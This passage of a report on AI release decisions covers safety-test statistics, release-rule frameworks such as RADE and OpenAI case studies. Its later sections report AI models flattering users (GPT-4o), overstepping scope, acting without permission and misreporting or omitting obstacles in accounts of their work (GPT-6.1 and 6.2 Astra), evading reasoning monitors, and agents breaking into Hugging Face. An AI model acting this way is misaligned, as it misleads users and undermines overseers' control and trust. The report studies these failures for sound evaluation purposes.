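The prompt-by-prompt comparison can be small and still catch a failure like Mistral's. If a configuration that uses fewer resources loses 15% of refusals, testing it on 20 harmful prompts that the old version refused has a 96% chance of exposing at least one loss. Small losses are much harder to rule out. Finding no losses on 500 such prompts is still consistent with a true loss rate of 0.6%, and Llama's four losses out of 484 are consistent with a rate of almost 2%. A developer whose safeguards leave little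 margin would need several thousand prompts, and should also include longer conversations. Even that takes only a few hours of computing for a small model, which is little compared with the savings from serving four times as many users on the same machine.

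## Combining the measures into a release rule

Developers usually have several configurations to choose from, and the most capable one may cost too much or the cheapest may fail too often. They need a rule that turns many metrics into one decision. They can discard any configuration that is worse than another on every metric, add up weighted scores, divide benefits by costs, or exclude every configuration that crosses a limit. Each rule can lead to a different choice from the same measurements.

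### Frontiers, weights, ratios and limits

One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) compares 24 versions of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder, run on a laptop, on 542 programming tasks. A 7-billion-parameter version stored at about 3 bits per weight solved 67.0% of the tasks and used 141 joules per solved task. A 3-billion-parameter version stored at about 5 bits per weight solved 67.5% and used 69 joules, so it dominates the larger one. Only six of the 24 versions were on the frontier.

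Discarding dominated candidates is safe if the metrics cover everything that matters and the numbers are accurate. When Patodiya counted the power of the whole laptop instead of just its processors and memory, one of the six versions dropped off the frontier and three others joined it. Frontiers also become less useful as metrics are added, because nearly every candidate does well on at least one. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) tested systems that look up evidence on scientific claims, and 42 of the 81 runs were on a frontier.

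Someone must still choose which version on the frontier to release. Patodiya's most accurate version solved about 74% of the tasks but used 2.6 times as much energy per solved task as the 3-billion-parameter version. Whether the added accuracy justifies the extra energy depends on the value of a solved task, which no test of the model can measure.

A *weighted sum* settles the choice by multiplying each metric by a weight and adding up the results. Maiorano scores the metrics from 0 to 1 and publishes three sets of weights for different priorities:

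| Metric | Cost first | Risk first | Speed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Compliance with policy | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Answers supported by the documents | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Finding the right documents | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Cost | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Response time | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

In a weighted total, a good result on one metric can make up for a bad result on another. Even with the risk-first weights, a system whose policy compliance falls from 100% to 90% loses only 0.025 points, which it can regain by raising its response-time score by 0.17. Maiorano therefore also fails any system that breaks a policy, such as the ban on asking customers for passwords, whatever its total score. When Maiorano removed key safety instructions from a system that sorts support tickets, policy compliance fell by more than 90 percentage points and the check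 blocked the release.

A *ratio* divides what a system delivers by what it costs. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that completes 20% of requests at $0.01 per request and one that completes 90% at $0.10. If a completed request is worth $1, the cheaper system has a ratio of 20 and the more expensive one a ratio of 9. But the cheaper system earns a net $0.19 per request and the more expensive one $0.80, so an operator who chose by ratio would give up 61 cents per request.

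Cost per successful task, another ratio, also favours the cheap system, at $0.05 against about $0.11. Energy per solved task can also favour a system that fails often. The version with the lowest figure in Patodiya's test solved only 40.6% of the tasks. A ratio is the right guide when money is short and requests are unlimited, since $100 buys 2,000 completed requests from the cheap system and about 900 from the better one. Most operators, though, have to handle whatever requests come in. They can still use ratios to compare systems that all complete enough of the work.

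A *hard limit* excludes every candidate that violates it, however good its other results are. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, requires a system to meet a threshold on every dimension, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. In *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), users decide for most metrics whether a failure blocks the release, sends the case to a person or is only recorded. To guard against careless settings, the gate always blocks a release that fails any metric on a fixed list, which includes personal data and secrets, even if someone has set that metric to "observe".

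### The RADE proposal

RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. Abbas and colleagues propose it as a way to use prices for ordinary costs and hard limits for severe harm. They apply it to the whole system, including its safeguards, its memory and the people who review its work. The cost per request is

C = inference + retries + human review + Σ pₖ × Lₖ

where pₖ is the probability of a failure of kind k and Lₖ is the damage it does in money. The sum includes only failures with a defensible price, such as wasted staff time. The quantity to maximise is

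RADE = U − λ × C

where U is the value of the requests that the system completes correctly, and λ converts costs into the same unit. If both are in dollars, λ is 1. The developer chooses the system with the highest RADE among those that meet four conditions:

- The probability of each kind of severe failure is no higher than its limit.
- The average response time is no longer than the maximum.
- The system sends or stores no more private data outside the permitted boundary than the limit allows.
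- The system needs no more computing capacity and memory than the budget allows.

Abbas and colleagues count severe failures only towards the limits, not in the sum, because adding a severity score to a dollar amount gives a number with no meaningful unit. Their limit on response time applies only to the average, but a developer can easily substitute a limit on tail latency.

The proposal is a framework without experiments, and its result depends on the values entered. Abbas and colleagues would not let the operator alone choose these values, since an operator benefits from low damage figures and loose limits. They want Lₖ to cover the damage to everyone affected, because otherwise a system can look efficient when the people it harms are cheap to compensate. Counting everyone can also lower the damage figure. A wrong €30 refund, for example, mostly moves money from the shop to a customer,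 so the damage is less than €30.

They also want each limit to hold for every affected group. Suppose an assistant has a severe-failure rate of 1% for the 5% of users who write in a less common language, and 0.05% for everyone else. The average is just under 0.1%, so the assistant would meet a 0.1% limit overall even though the smaller group's rate is ten times that limit.

### Choosing between three candidates

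Suppose a company has three candidates for an assistant:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| Cost per request | $0.05 | $0.12 | $0.10 |
| Severe-failure rate | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| Severe failures per million requests | 800 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Net value per request at $1 per task, severe failures unpriced | $0.75 | $0.76 | $0.82 |

None of them dominates another, so the frontier doesn't help. A limit of 0.1% on severe failures excludes C. If a completed task is worth v dollars, B then beats A when

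0.88v − 0.12 > 0.80v − 0.05

which means when v is more than about $0.88. At $1 per task, the company should choose B by a margin of one cent.

Without a limit, the company would have to put a price S on a severe failure. With tasks worth $1, C beats B when

0.82 − 0.003S > 0.76 − 0.0009S

which means when S is below about $29. B wins if the price is between $29 and $100, and A wins if it is higher. C therefore looks best to a company that counts only a small refund as the damage, and A looks best to one that takes the harm seriously.

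### The argument for limiting severe harm

Abbas and colleagues' case for keeping severe harm out of the sum can be set out in steps:

1. A harm can enter the sum only if it has a price in the same unit as the benefits.
2. Some harms, such as a severe medical error or the exposure of sensitive personal data, have no defensible price. People can say only that one is worse than another.
3. An invented price can still decide the result, and the operator has an interest in choosing a low one.
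4. Enough benefit can outweigh any harm that has a price. Small conveniences for many customers could then justify serious injuries to a few people who never accepted the risk.
5. The developer should therefore set a maximum rate for severe failures and compare only the candidates that stay within it.

The third step is the most convincing. In the example, raising the price from $25 to $50 changes the choice from C to B, and few people could explain why one price is right and the other wrong. The second step is easier to dispute. Governments put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death when they plan roads, and courts award damages for injuries. But those figures come from public procedures that people can challenge, while a developer's private estimate does not.

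The fourth step proves less than it seems to, because a limit of 0.1% still allows 1,000 severe failures per million requests. The limit caps how many people are harmed for the convenience of others, but it doesn't prevent that harm.

### Whether every limit implies a price

An economist might object that a limit is just an unstated price. In the example, choosing B over C gives up 6 cents per request to avoid 0.0021 severe failures, or about $29 per failure avoided. Choosing B over A accepts 0.0001 more severe failures per request to gain one cent, or $100 per additional failure. Choosing B therefore makes sense only if avoiding a severe failure is worth between about $29 and $100.

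*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows that a planner with complete knowledge can control an activity equally well by setting a price or ordering a quantity, so one method is better than the other only when there is uncertainty. Managers who tell their engineers that a severe failure costs $50 don't know how many failures the engineers will accept, while managers who set a limit know the maximum but not what it will cost to meet. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for flights might bring too few planes, so ordering the right number is better even if it costs more. Severe AI failures often resemble this case, because a developer can recover from overspending more easily than a victim can recover from an injury.

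The implied price also depends on which candidates are available. If C cost $0.15 per request instead of $0.10, choosing B over C would imply a price of only about $5 per failure avoided, even though the company's view of the harm and its limit would be the same.

Even the right price may not reproduce the effect of a limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on decision problems with several objectives, explains that converting limits into prices may add solutions that break the limits. In the example, the company could send about 95% of requests to B and 5% to C. That mixture has a severe-failure rate of 0.1% and a slightly higher net value than B alone. At a price of about $28.57 per severe failure, B, C and every mixture of the two have the same net value, so an engineer who went by the price alone could send everything to C and exceed the limit threefold.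 Even in the 95/5 mixture, the users who get C face more than three times the risk of the others. A separate limit for each group would rule out this mixture if the company always sent the same people to C.

Implied prices are still a useful check. If the severe failure is a leaked medical record, $100 is surely too low, and the company should choose A. RADE as proposed does not account for this, because it does not count reductions in severe failures below the limit. Even a candidate with a severe-failure rate of 0.001% would lose to B if it earned a fraction of a cent less per request. The simplest fix is to keep the limit and add a minimum price for severe failures. The price would then favour the safer of two acceptable candidates, but no benefit could justify exceeding the limit.

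### Arbitrary limits and limits too low to verify

Nobody can prove that 0.1% is acceptable and 0.11% is not. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that setting such limits means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty. It also warns that limits can tempt companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. It still favours limits, partly because they make companies act on their estimates and prevent them from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the result.

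A price is no less arbitrary, and the exact limit often doesn't matter. In the example, any limit from 0.09% to just under 0.3% leads to the same choice. A developer should work out this range and worry if a small change to the limit would reverse the decision.

A more serious objection is that very low rates can't be verified. By the 3/n rule, showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A candidate whose true rate is close to the limit needs far more. Even if the results matched the true rates exactly, A would need about 70,000 tests to show it meets the 0.1% limit, and B would need about 275,000. With fewer tests, a strict company would have to reject B.

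Pricing the harm doesn't avoid this problem, because the expected damage also depends on the failure rate. If a failure costs $1 million and the tests show only that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the expected damage could be anything from almost nothing to $100 per request. A limit at least gives the developer a clear default, which is not to release a system that hasn't been shown to meet it.

Developers can often change the system so that they don't have to verify such a low rate for the model. Abbas and colleagues suggest letting a support assistant explain a refund but requiring a separate check before it pays one. If the model attempts a forbidden payment in 0.1% of cases and the check misses 1% of those, one case in 100,000 gets through. Testers can establish the two rates separately with thousands of tests, but testing the combination directly would take about 300,000. They also have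 to test whether the model and the check tend to fail on the same cases. If they do, multiplying the two rates gives the wrong answer.

### Margins and uncertainty

A release rule should compare the upper bound on the failure rate, not the rate seen in tests, with the allowed limit. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a release gate of this kind for robots. The lower bound on task success must be high enough, the upper bound on unsafe actions must be low enough, and the slowest 1% of responses must meet the deadline. A robot has to meet these requirements in every safety-critical situation, so good results in easy situations can't make up for a failure in a dangerous one.

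The gate returns only pass or fail, so Yang and colleagues also record the *margin*, the distance between each result and its limit. In one of their hypothetical examples, a robot acts unsafely in 4 of 1,500 episodes. The observed rate is 0.27%, and the upper bound is 0.61%, which leaves a margin of 0.39 percentage points below the 1% limit. The slowest 1% of responses take 60 milliseconds or more, and the deadline is 100 milliseconds, so the margin is 40 milliseconds.

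A later check finds 10 unsafe actions in 2,000 episodes and a response time of 88 milliseconds. The upper bound is 0.85%, and the margins have shrunk to 0.15 percentage points and 12 milliseconds. The robot still passes, but a software update that needs slightly more computation could now push it past the deadline. The rise in unsafe actions is less informative, because chance would produce a difference that large fairly often. Yang and colleagues advise against combining the margins into one number, since percentage points and milliseconds have no common unit.

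### Showing that a cheaper system is not much worse

Developers often want to replace a working system with a cheaper one. They only need to show that the new system isn't meaningfully worse. Statisticians call this *non-inferiority testing*. According to *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), the tester chooses the largest acceptable loss in advance, and the new system passes if the data rule out a loss that large. If d is the new system's performance minus the old one's, and Δ is the largest acceptable loss, then the lower confidence bound on d has to be above −Δ.

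A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how this works with real patients. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to normal reading or to reading with AI. The AI sorted the examinations into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The trial would accept the AI method if the results ruled out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers.

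| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below the limit of 1.20, so the AI method passed. It would have failed with a margin of 15%. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range includes 1. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the same result as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

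In return, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. A 20% increase would have meant about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, so the margin was a judgment about how much risk a large reduction in workload could justify. The better detection makes it unlikely that such an increase occurred. But Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

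A tester who picks the margin after seeing the results can usually find one that the new system meets. Patodiya acknowledges choosing a margin of 3 percentage points afterwards to compare the 3-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion-parameter one, which uses twice the energy per solved task. Given the data, the smaller model could be up to 2.4 points worse, so it passes, but it would fail with a margin of 2 points. Patodiya also says that the verdicts on precision would be the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points.

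If each new version is allowed up to 20% more failures than the last, four replacements could double the failure rate (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A developer should also compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the first version released.

### A release gate over 38 runs

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed a release gate for four weeks on a marketing assistant built from eight cooperating agents. The assistant was still in internal use and went through more than 20 releases. Every time developers merged new code, the gate ran a set of test scenarios and compared five metrics with fixed thresholds:

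| Metric | Threshold | Worst result in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | At least 80% | 91.5% |
| Keeping track of earlier turns in research conversations | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time (p95) | Under 15 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% |
| Evidence coverage (answers that cite a source when they need one) | At least 80% | 50% |

The gate promoted builds that met every threshold and rejected those with any result below 70% of its threshold. Engineers decided on the rest. The gate promoted 36 builds and rejected two, the first two in the series. Both had an evidence coverage of 50%, below the rejection line of 56%, but had completed 100% of their tasks and passed 97% of their safety tests. Their four percentage scores averaged about 87%, so a rule based on the average could easily have let them through.

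Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with some metrics removed. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted both rejected builds. Without the safety metric, every decision would have been the same. This doesn't mean that the safety metric is useless, since it wouldn't be expected to change decisions about builds without safety problems. The comparison also can't show how many bad builds the whole gate missed, because the only severe failures it counts are the two that the gate rejected.

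Some evidence suggests that the gate missed bad answers. Maiorano took 60 answers, 40 of which had passed the automatic checks, and had two people and a language model judge them without seeing the verdicts. The language model rejected 9 of the 40 that had passed, for problems such as invented product features. One person agreed with the automatic verdicts on only 67% of the answers, and the other on only 63%. Part of the disagreement arose because 16 of the 20 answers that failed the checks had failed for being slow, which a reader of the text couldn't see.

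Passing the safety threshold can show very little about rare failures. Maiorano describes the 95% threshold as a near-zero tolerance for guardrail failures, but it allows one failure in 20. The largest test set had 133 scenarios, and only some of them tested safety. Even if all 133 had, a build could have failed six and still passed with 95.5%, and the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 9%. With no failures, the upper bound would have been 2.2%, so the company could not use this test to show that a build met a limit of 1%.

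A test of this size can still catch a badly broken safeguard. A build that fails 20% of safety cases would almost never pass a 133-case test that allows six failures. A build that fails 10% would pass about once in 50 attempts, and one that fails 5% would pass about half the time. If engineers can rerun a failed test once without changing the build, the one that fails 5% of cases passes about three times in four, so the team also has to limit the number of attempts.

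### Staged rollout and rollback

Test scenarios never match real use exactly, so a careful developer keeps testing during the release, in stages. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a *shadow run*, in which the new version receives real inputs but nobody acts on its outputs, followed by a *canary release* to a small number of robots or a restricted area. The developer compares the new version with the old one on success, unsafe actions, response time, human interventions and energy, separately for each kind of situation. Thresholds set beforehand determine whether the new version goes to everyone or is automatically rolled back.

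A shadow run is the safest way to get realistic inputs, but it can't show the consequences of the system's outputs. If a shadow assistant gives a customer bad advice, the customer never sees it or replies to it. A canary release shows the consequences because real people experience them. A service with a million requests a day could send 1% of them to the new version and have 10,000 results by the next morning. If none were severe failures, the upper bound on the severe failure rate would be 0.03%. If the new version were as unsafe as C, about 30 severe failures would be expected.

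The rule for rolling back has to allow for chance. If the company went back to the old version after a single severe failure, it would stop B within the first 1,000 requests 59% of the time, although B meets the limit. If it waited for 17 severe failures in 10,000 requests, it would stop C more than 99% of the time and B only about 1% of the time, but 17 people would have suffered a severe failure first. That is acceptable when the failure is a wrong refund, which the company can correct, but not when it is a fatal drug dose. For irreversible harm, the evidence has to come from tests, shadow runs and supervised use.

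Supervision makes the results harder to interpret. When a person stops a robot, nobody learns whether it would have caused an accident. Yang and colleagues give the example of 500 episodes with no known accidents and 12 interventions. Without supervision, the share of those episodes ending in an accident could have been anywhere from 0 to 2.4%. If the developer counts every intervention as an accident, the upper bound is about 3.9%. Reporting a rate of zero would be misleading if the developer planned to remove the supervisors.

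Rolling back restores the software but doesn't return money or make leaked data private again. It also works only if the developer has kept the whole previous configuration. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, a camera update leaves a robot's task success at 96% but raises its slowest response times from 72 to 128 milliseconds, past the 100-millisecond deadline. They advise restricting the robot's movement at once, halting the rollout, and restoring the last approved combination of camera software, model and calibration settings. Restoring only the model wouldn't help, because the model hadn't changed.

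An unchanged system can also fall below a threshold after release if its mix of tasks changes. Yang and colleagues describe a robot fleet with success rates of 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% on four kinds of task. At release, the 86% task makes up 5% of the work, and overall success is 96.2%. When that task grows to 20% of the work, mostly replacing the easiest task, overall success falls to 94.25%, below a service target of 95%. Developers therefore need to record which tasks a system performs as well as how often it succeeds, and repeat the release tests when the mix changes.

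## How developers and laws weigh safety and resources

Companies rarely publish enough about a release decision to show whether they used a release gate. OpenAI has described several of its decisions in more detail than most companies have, including one it got wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the launch:

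| Evidence before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | They seemed to like it |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Staff who tried the model by hand | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

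OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because users in the trial had responded well. It avoided a delay by setting aside the only evidence that pointed to the problem, and later called this "the wrong call".

The trial was a weak check because OpenAI judged it partly by the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT, and it had also used those ratings as a new reward in training the model. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good, and adding more users would not have fixed this. OpenAI also thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

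OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but some people had used the faulty version for up to five days and may already have acted on its advice.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It had used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, but now promised to treat these behaviours, and problems with reliability or personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some releases early, and said it would announce even small updates. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when the numbers look good.

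That last promise matters most and is the hardest to check, because "slightly off" has no defined threshold. Staff who try every update will dislike some harmless ones, and a company that stopped each time would release very little. A workable rule would be to write a test before launch whenever staff object. In this case, that might have delayed OpenAI's launch by a week or two.

### How GPT-6 Astra came to be released

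OpenAI has had written rules for the most dangerous capabilities since 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the *High* level in an area if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the *Critical* level if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

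In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The model got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Since it could have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, and Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development in this case until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had specified none in 2025, so it had to write the standard while already training the model that needed it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company then paused some frontier training for two weeks. Smaller work continued under stricter controls, and a large training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in a single post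 that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient.

The safeguards may well be good, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with, and "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify a maximum probability of harm. The company defined the requirement and concluded that it had met it within the same few weeks.

OpenAI accepted the loss of weeks of development and new monitoring that uses about 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors. The monitoring can also interrupt customers' work. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the next action, and in the API the task stops. OpenAI said at the outset that these checks would cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

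### GPT-6.1 shelved, GPT-6.2 released

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on telling users what work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

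The model was also less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is finished. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain described a trade-off between reducing laziness and preventing oversteps. An agent that gives up at every obstacle never oversteps its authority. If an old model finishes 800 of 1,000 tasks and oversteps in one, and a new model finishes 900 and oversteps in five, the new one finishes 25 more tasks for each additional overstep. A company that weighs oversteps against finished tasks might accept that, but a company with a limit of two oversteps per 1,000 tasks could not. Jain spoke of a bar, which suggests a limit, but her statement gave neither the limit nor the model's score.

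OpenAI gave up a product launch the day before its annual developer conference and just after Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so it lost time and sales but not the whole investment.

Fifty days later it published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and released GPT-6.2 Astra. Put side by side, the published reasons for the first decision and the findings that thezvi quotes from the card look like this:

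| | GPT-6.1 Astra (shelved) | GPT-6.2 Astra (released) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in general | Worse than its predecessor on deception and scope | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests |
| Reporting on its own work | Below the bar | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Not among the stated reasons | Worse, after which OpenAI adjusted what it refuses |
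| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Not among the stated reasons | Better at it than GPT-6 Astra in some tests |

The second row shows that both models had become worse at telling users about their own work, yet OpenAI released only GPT-6.2. The decline may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2, or failures of scope may have been the real reason OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1. OpenAI may also have tolerated in November something it wouldn't have tolerated in September. Its public explanations are consistent with all three possibilities.

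The card has a section called "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI can evidently measure the behaviour. Locating the line would require both models' scores on that test, the margins of error and the threshold.

The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is only moderately reassuring, because that model went out of scope more often than its predecessor in the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that those tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and that GPT-5.5 made no such attacks in a smaller set of tests. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

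GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model that OpenAI released at the High level for self-improvement, which means the model helps about as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. This rating could not have blocked the release under the 2025 framework, which requires stronger security at that level but no safeguards specific to deployment. OpenAI said it had expanded its monitoring and containment anyway.

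The same release is far more exact on the commercial side, so customers can calculate their savings but not how close the model came to being held back. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, and $0.40 for cached input, a 60% cut. It also reports a score 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost.

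### The release rules of three companies

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published rules of the same general kind. All three companies look for dangerous capabilities and require more protection once a model has them:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) |
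| What triggers stronger rules | High and Critical levels in three areas | Capability thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons or for automated AI research | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
| What the company has to show | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Its safeguards and remaining risks, in regular risk reports | A safety case that the risk is acceptable |
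| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance councils |
| Who oversees the decision | A committee of the board | The board and a trust that elects some of its members | Google's own management |

OpenAI's rules have been changing fastest. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new framework was coming. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the existing framework dated from 2023, and the company wanted alignment and security safeguards in place earlier in development.

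In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement-learning run without structured safety documents. Ideally, these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

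By November, OpenAI required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that these requirements slow releases. It also says that the internal safety group "may" review decisions made under them, so some decisions could be made without the group seeing them.

The published rules make safety a condition of release but leave resource use to commercial judgement, since none of the three documents sets a maximum for cost, energy or water. The safety condition covers only extreme harms. Flattery isn't among OpenAI's three areas, so the GPT-4o update could not have broken the framework, and OpenAI had to extend its ordinary launch process to catch the next flattering update. Resources also affect how the company applies the condition. More monitoring uses more computation and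 another month of testing delays sales, so deciding that safeguards are "sufficient" includes deciding that more of them wouldn't be worth the extra computation or delay.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder reports that OpenAI may do this only if the overall level of risk does not rise.

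Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similarly qualified their safety commitments. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without them. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it drops a promise to pause training whenever safeguards fell short. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

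The reasoning has some merit. Safeguards prevent little harm when attackers can get the same help from another model, as with the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the Amazon report. A careful company that stops while careless ones continue may also lose its influence over how the technology develops.

Small additions can accumulate, though. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 2% yearly risk of a disaster, and each further unprotected model adds 0.2 percentage points. If five more companies each release one, each can truthfully say that its own contribution is minor, but together they raise the risk from 2% to 3%. A strict reading of OpenAI's condition would rule out even the first 0.2 points, but no company can measure the risk precisely enough to detect so small an increase.

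The clause also assumes that a company can judge its rivals' safeguards. OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That would make it hard for OpenAI to tell when it is being more careful than its rivals, and therefore when the clause applies.

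### GPT-4.5 and decisions made on cost

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4.5 from its API is the clearest example of a decision based on resource use. When OpenAI launched the model as a research preview in February 2025, it warned that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in the API because the model needed so much computation. In April, when it announced GPT-4.1, it told developers that it would switch GPT-4.5 off in the API on 14 July because GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many key capabilities at much lower cost and latency.

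| Price per million tokens | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $75 | $2 |
| Output | $150 | $8 |

A request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output cost $0.90 with GPT-4.5 and $0.028 with GPT-4.1, about one thirty-second as much. GPT-4.5 stayed slightly ahead on some tests of academic knowledge, and OpenAI acknowledged that developers liked its writing, humour and nuance. Developers lost these advantages when OpenAI withdrew the model, and OpenAI regained computing capacity that it wanted for building future models. Price alone can't have forced the withdrawal, because developers willing to pay $0.90 could have kept paying it, so the scarce resource was probably hardware.

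No safety rule required or governed OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4.5. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5 but launched GPT-4.1 without one, telling TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Developers who followed OpenAI's advice to switch therefore moved to a model with no published safety report. The withdrawal was reasonable on cost, but a developer with a refund assistant built on GPT-4.5 would have had to repeat all its safety tests on OpenAI's timetable.

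Energy use is not among the stated reasons in any of these cases. It matters to companies because it affects their electricity bills and depends on the supply of data centres, so a model that uses too much energy will usually also cost too much. Where electricity is cheap but polluting, a model can use a lot of energy without costing too much, and no published release rule would make a company choose the cleaner option.

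### What the laws require

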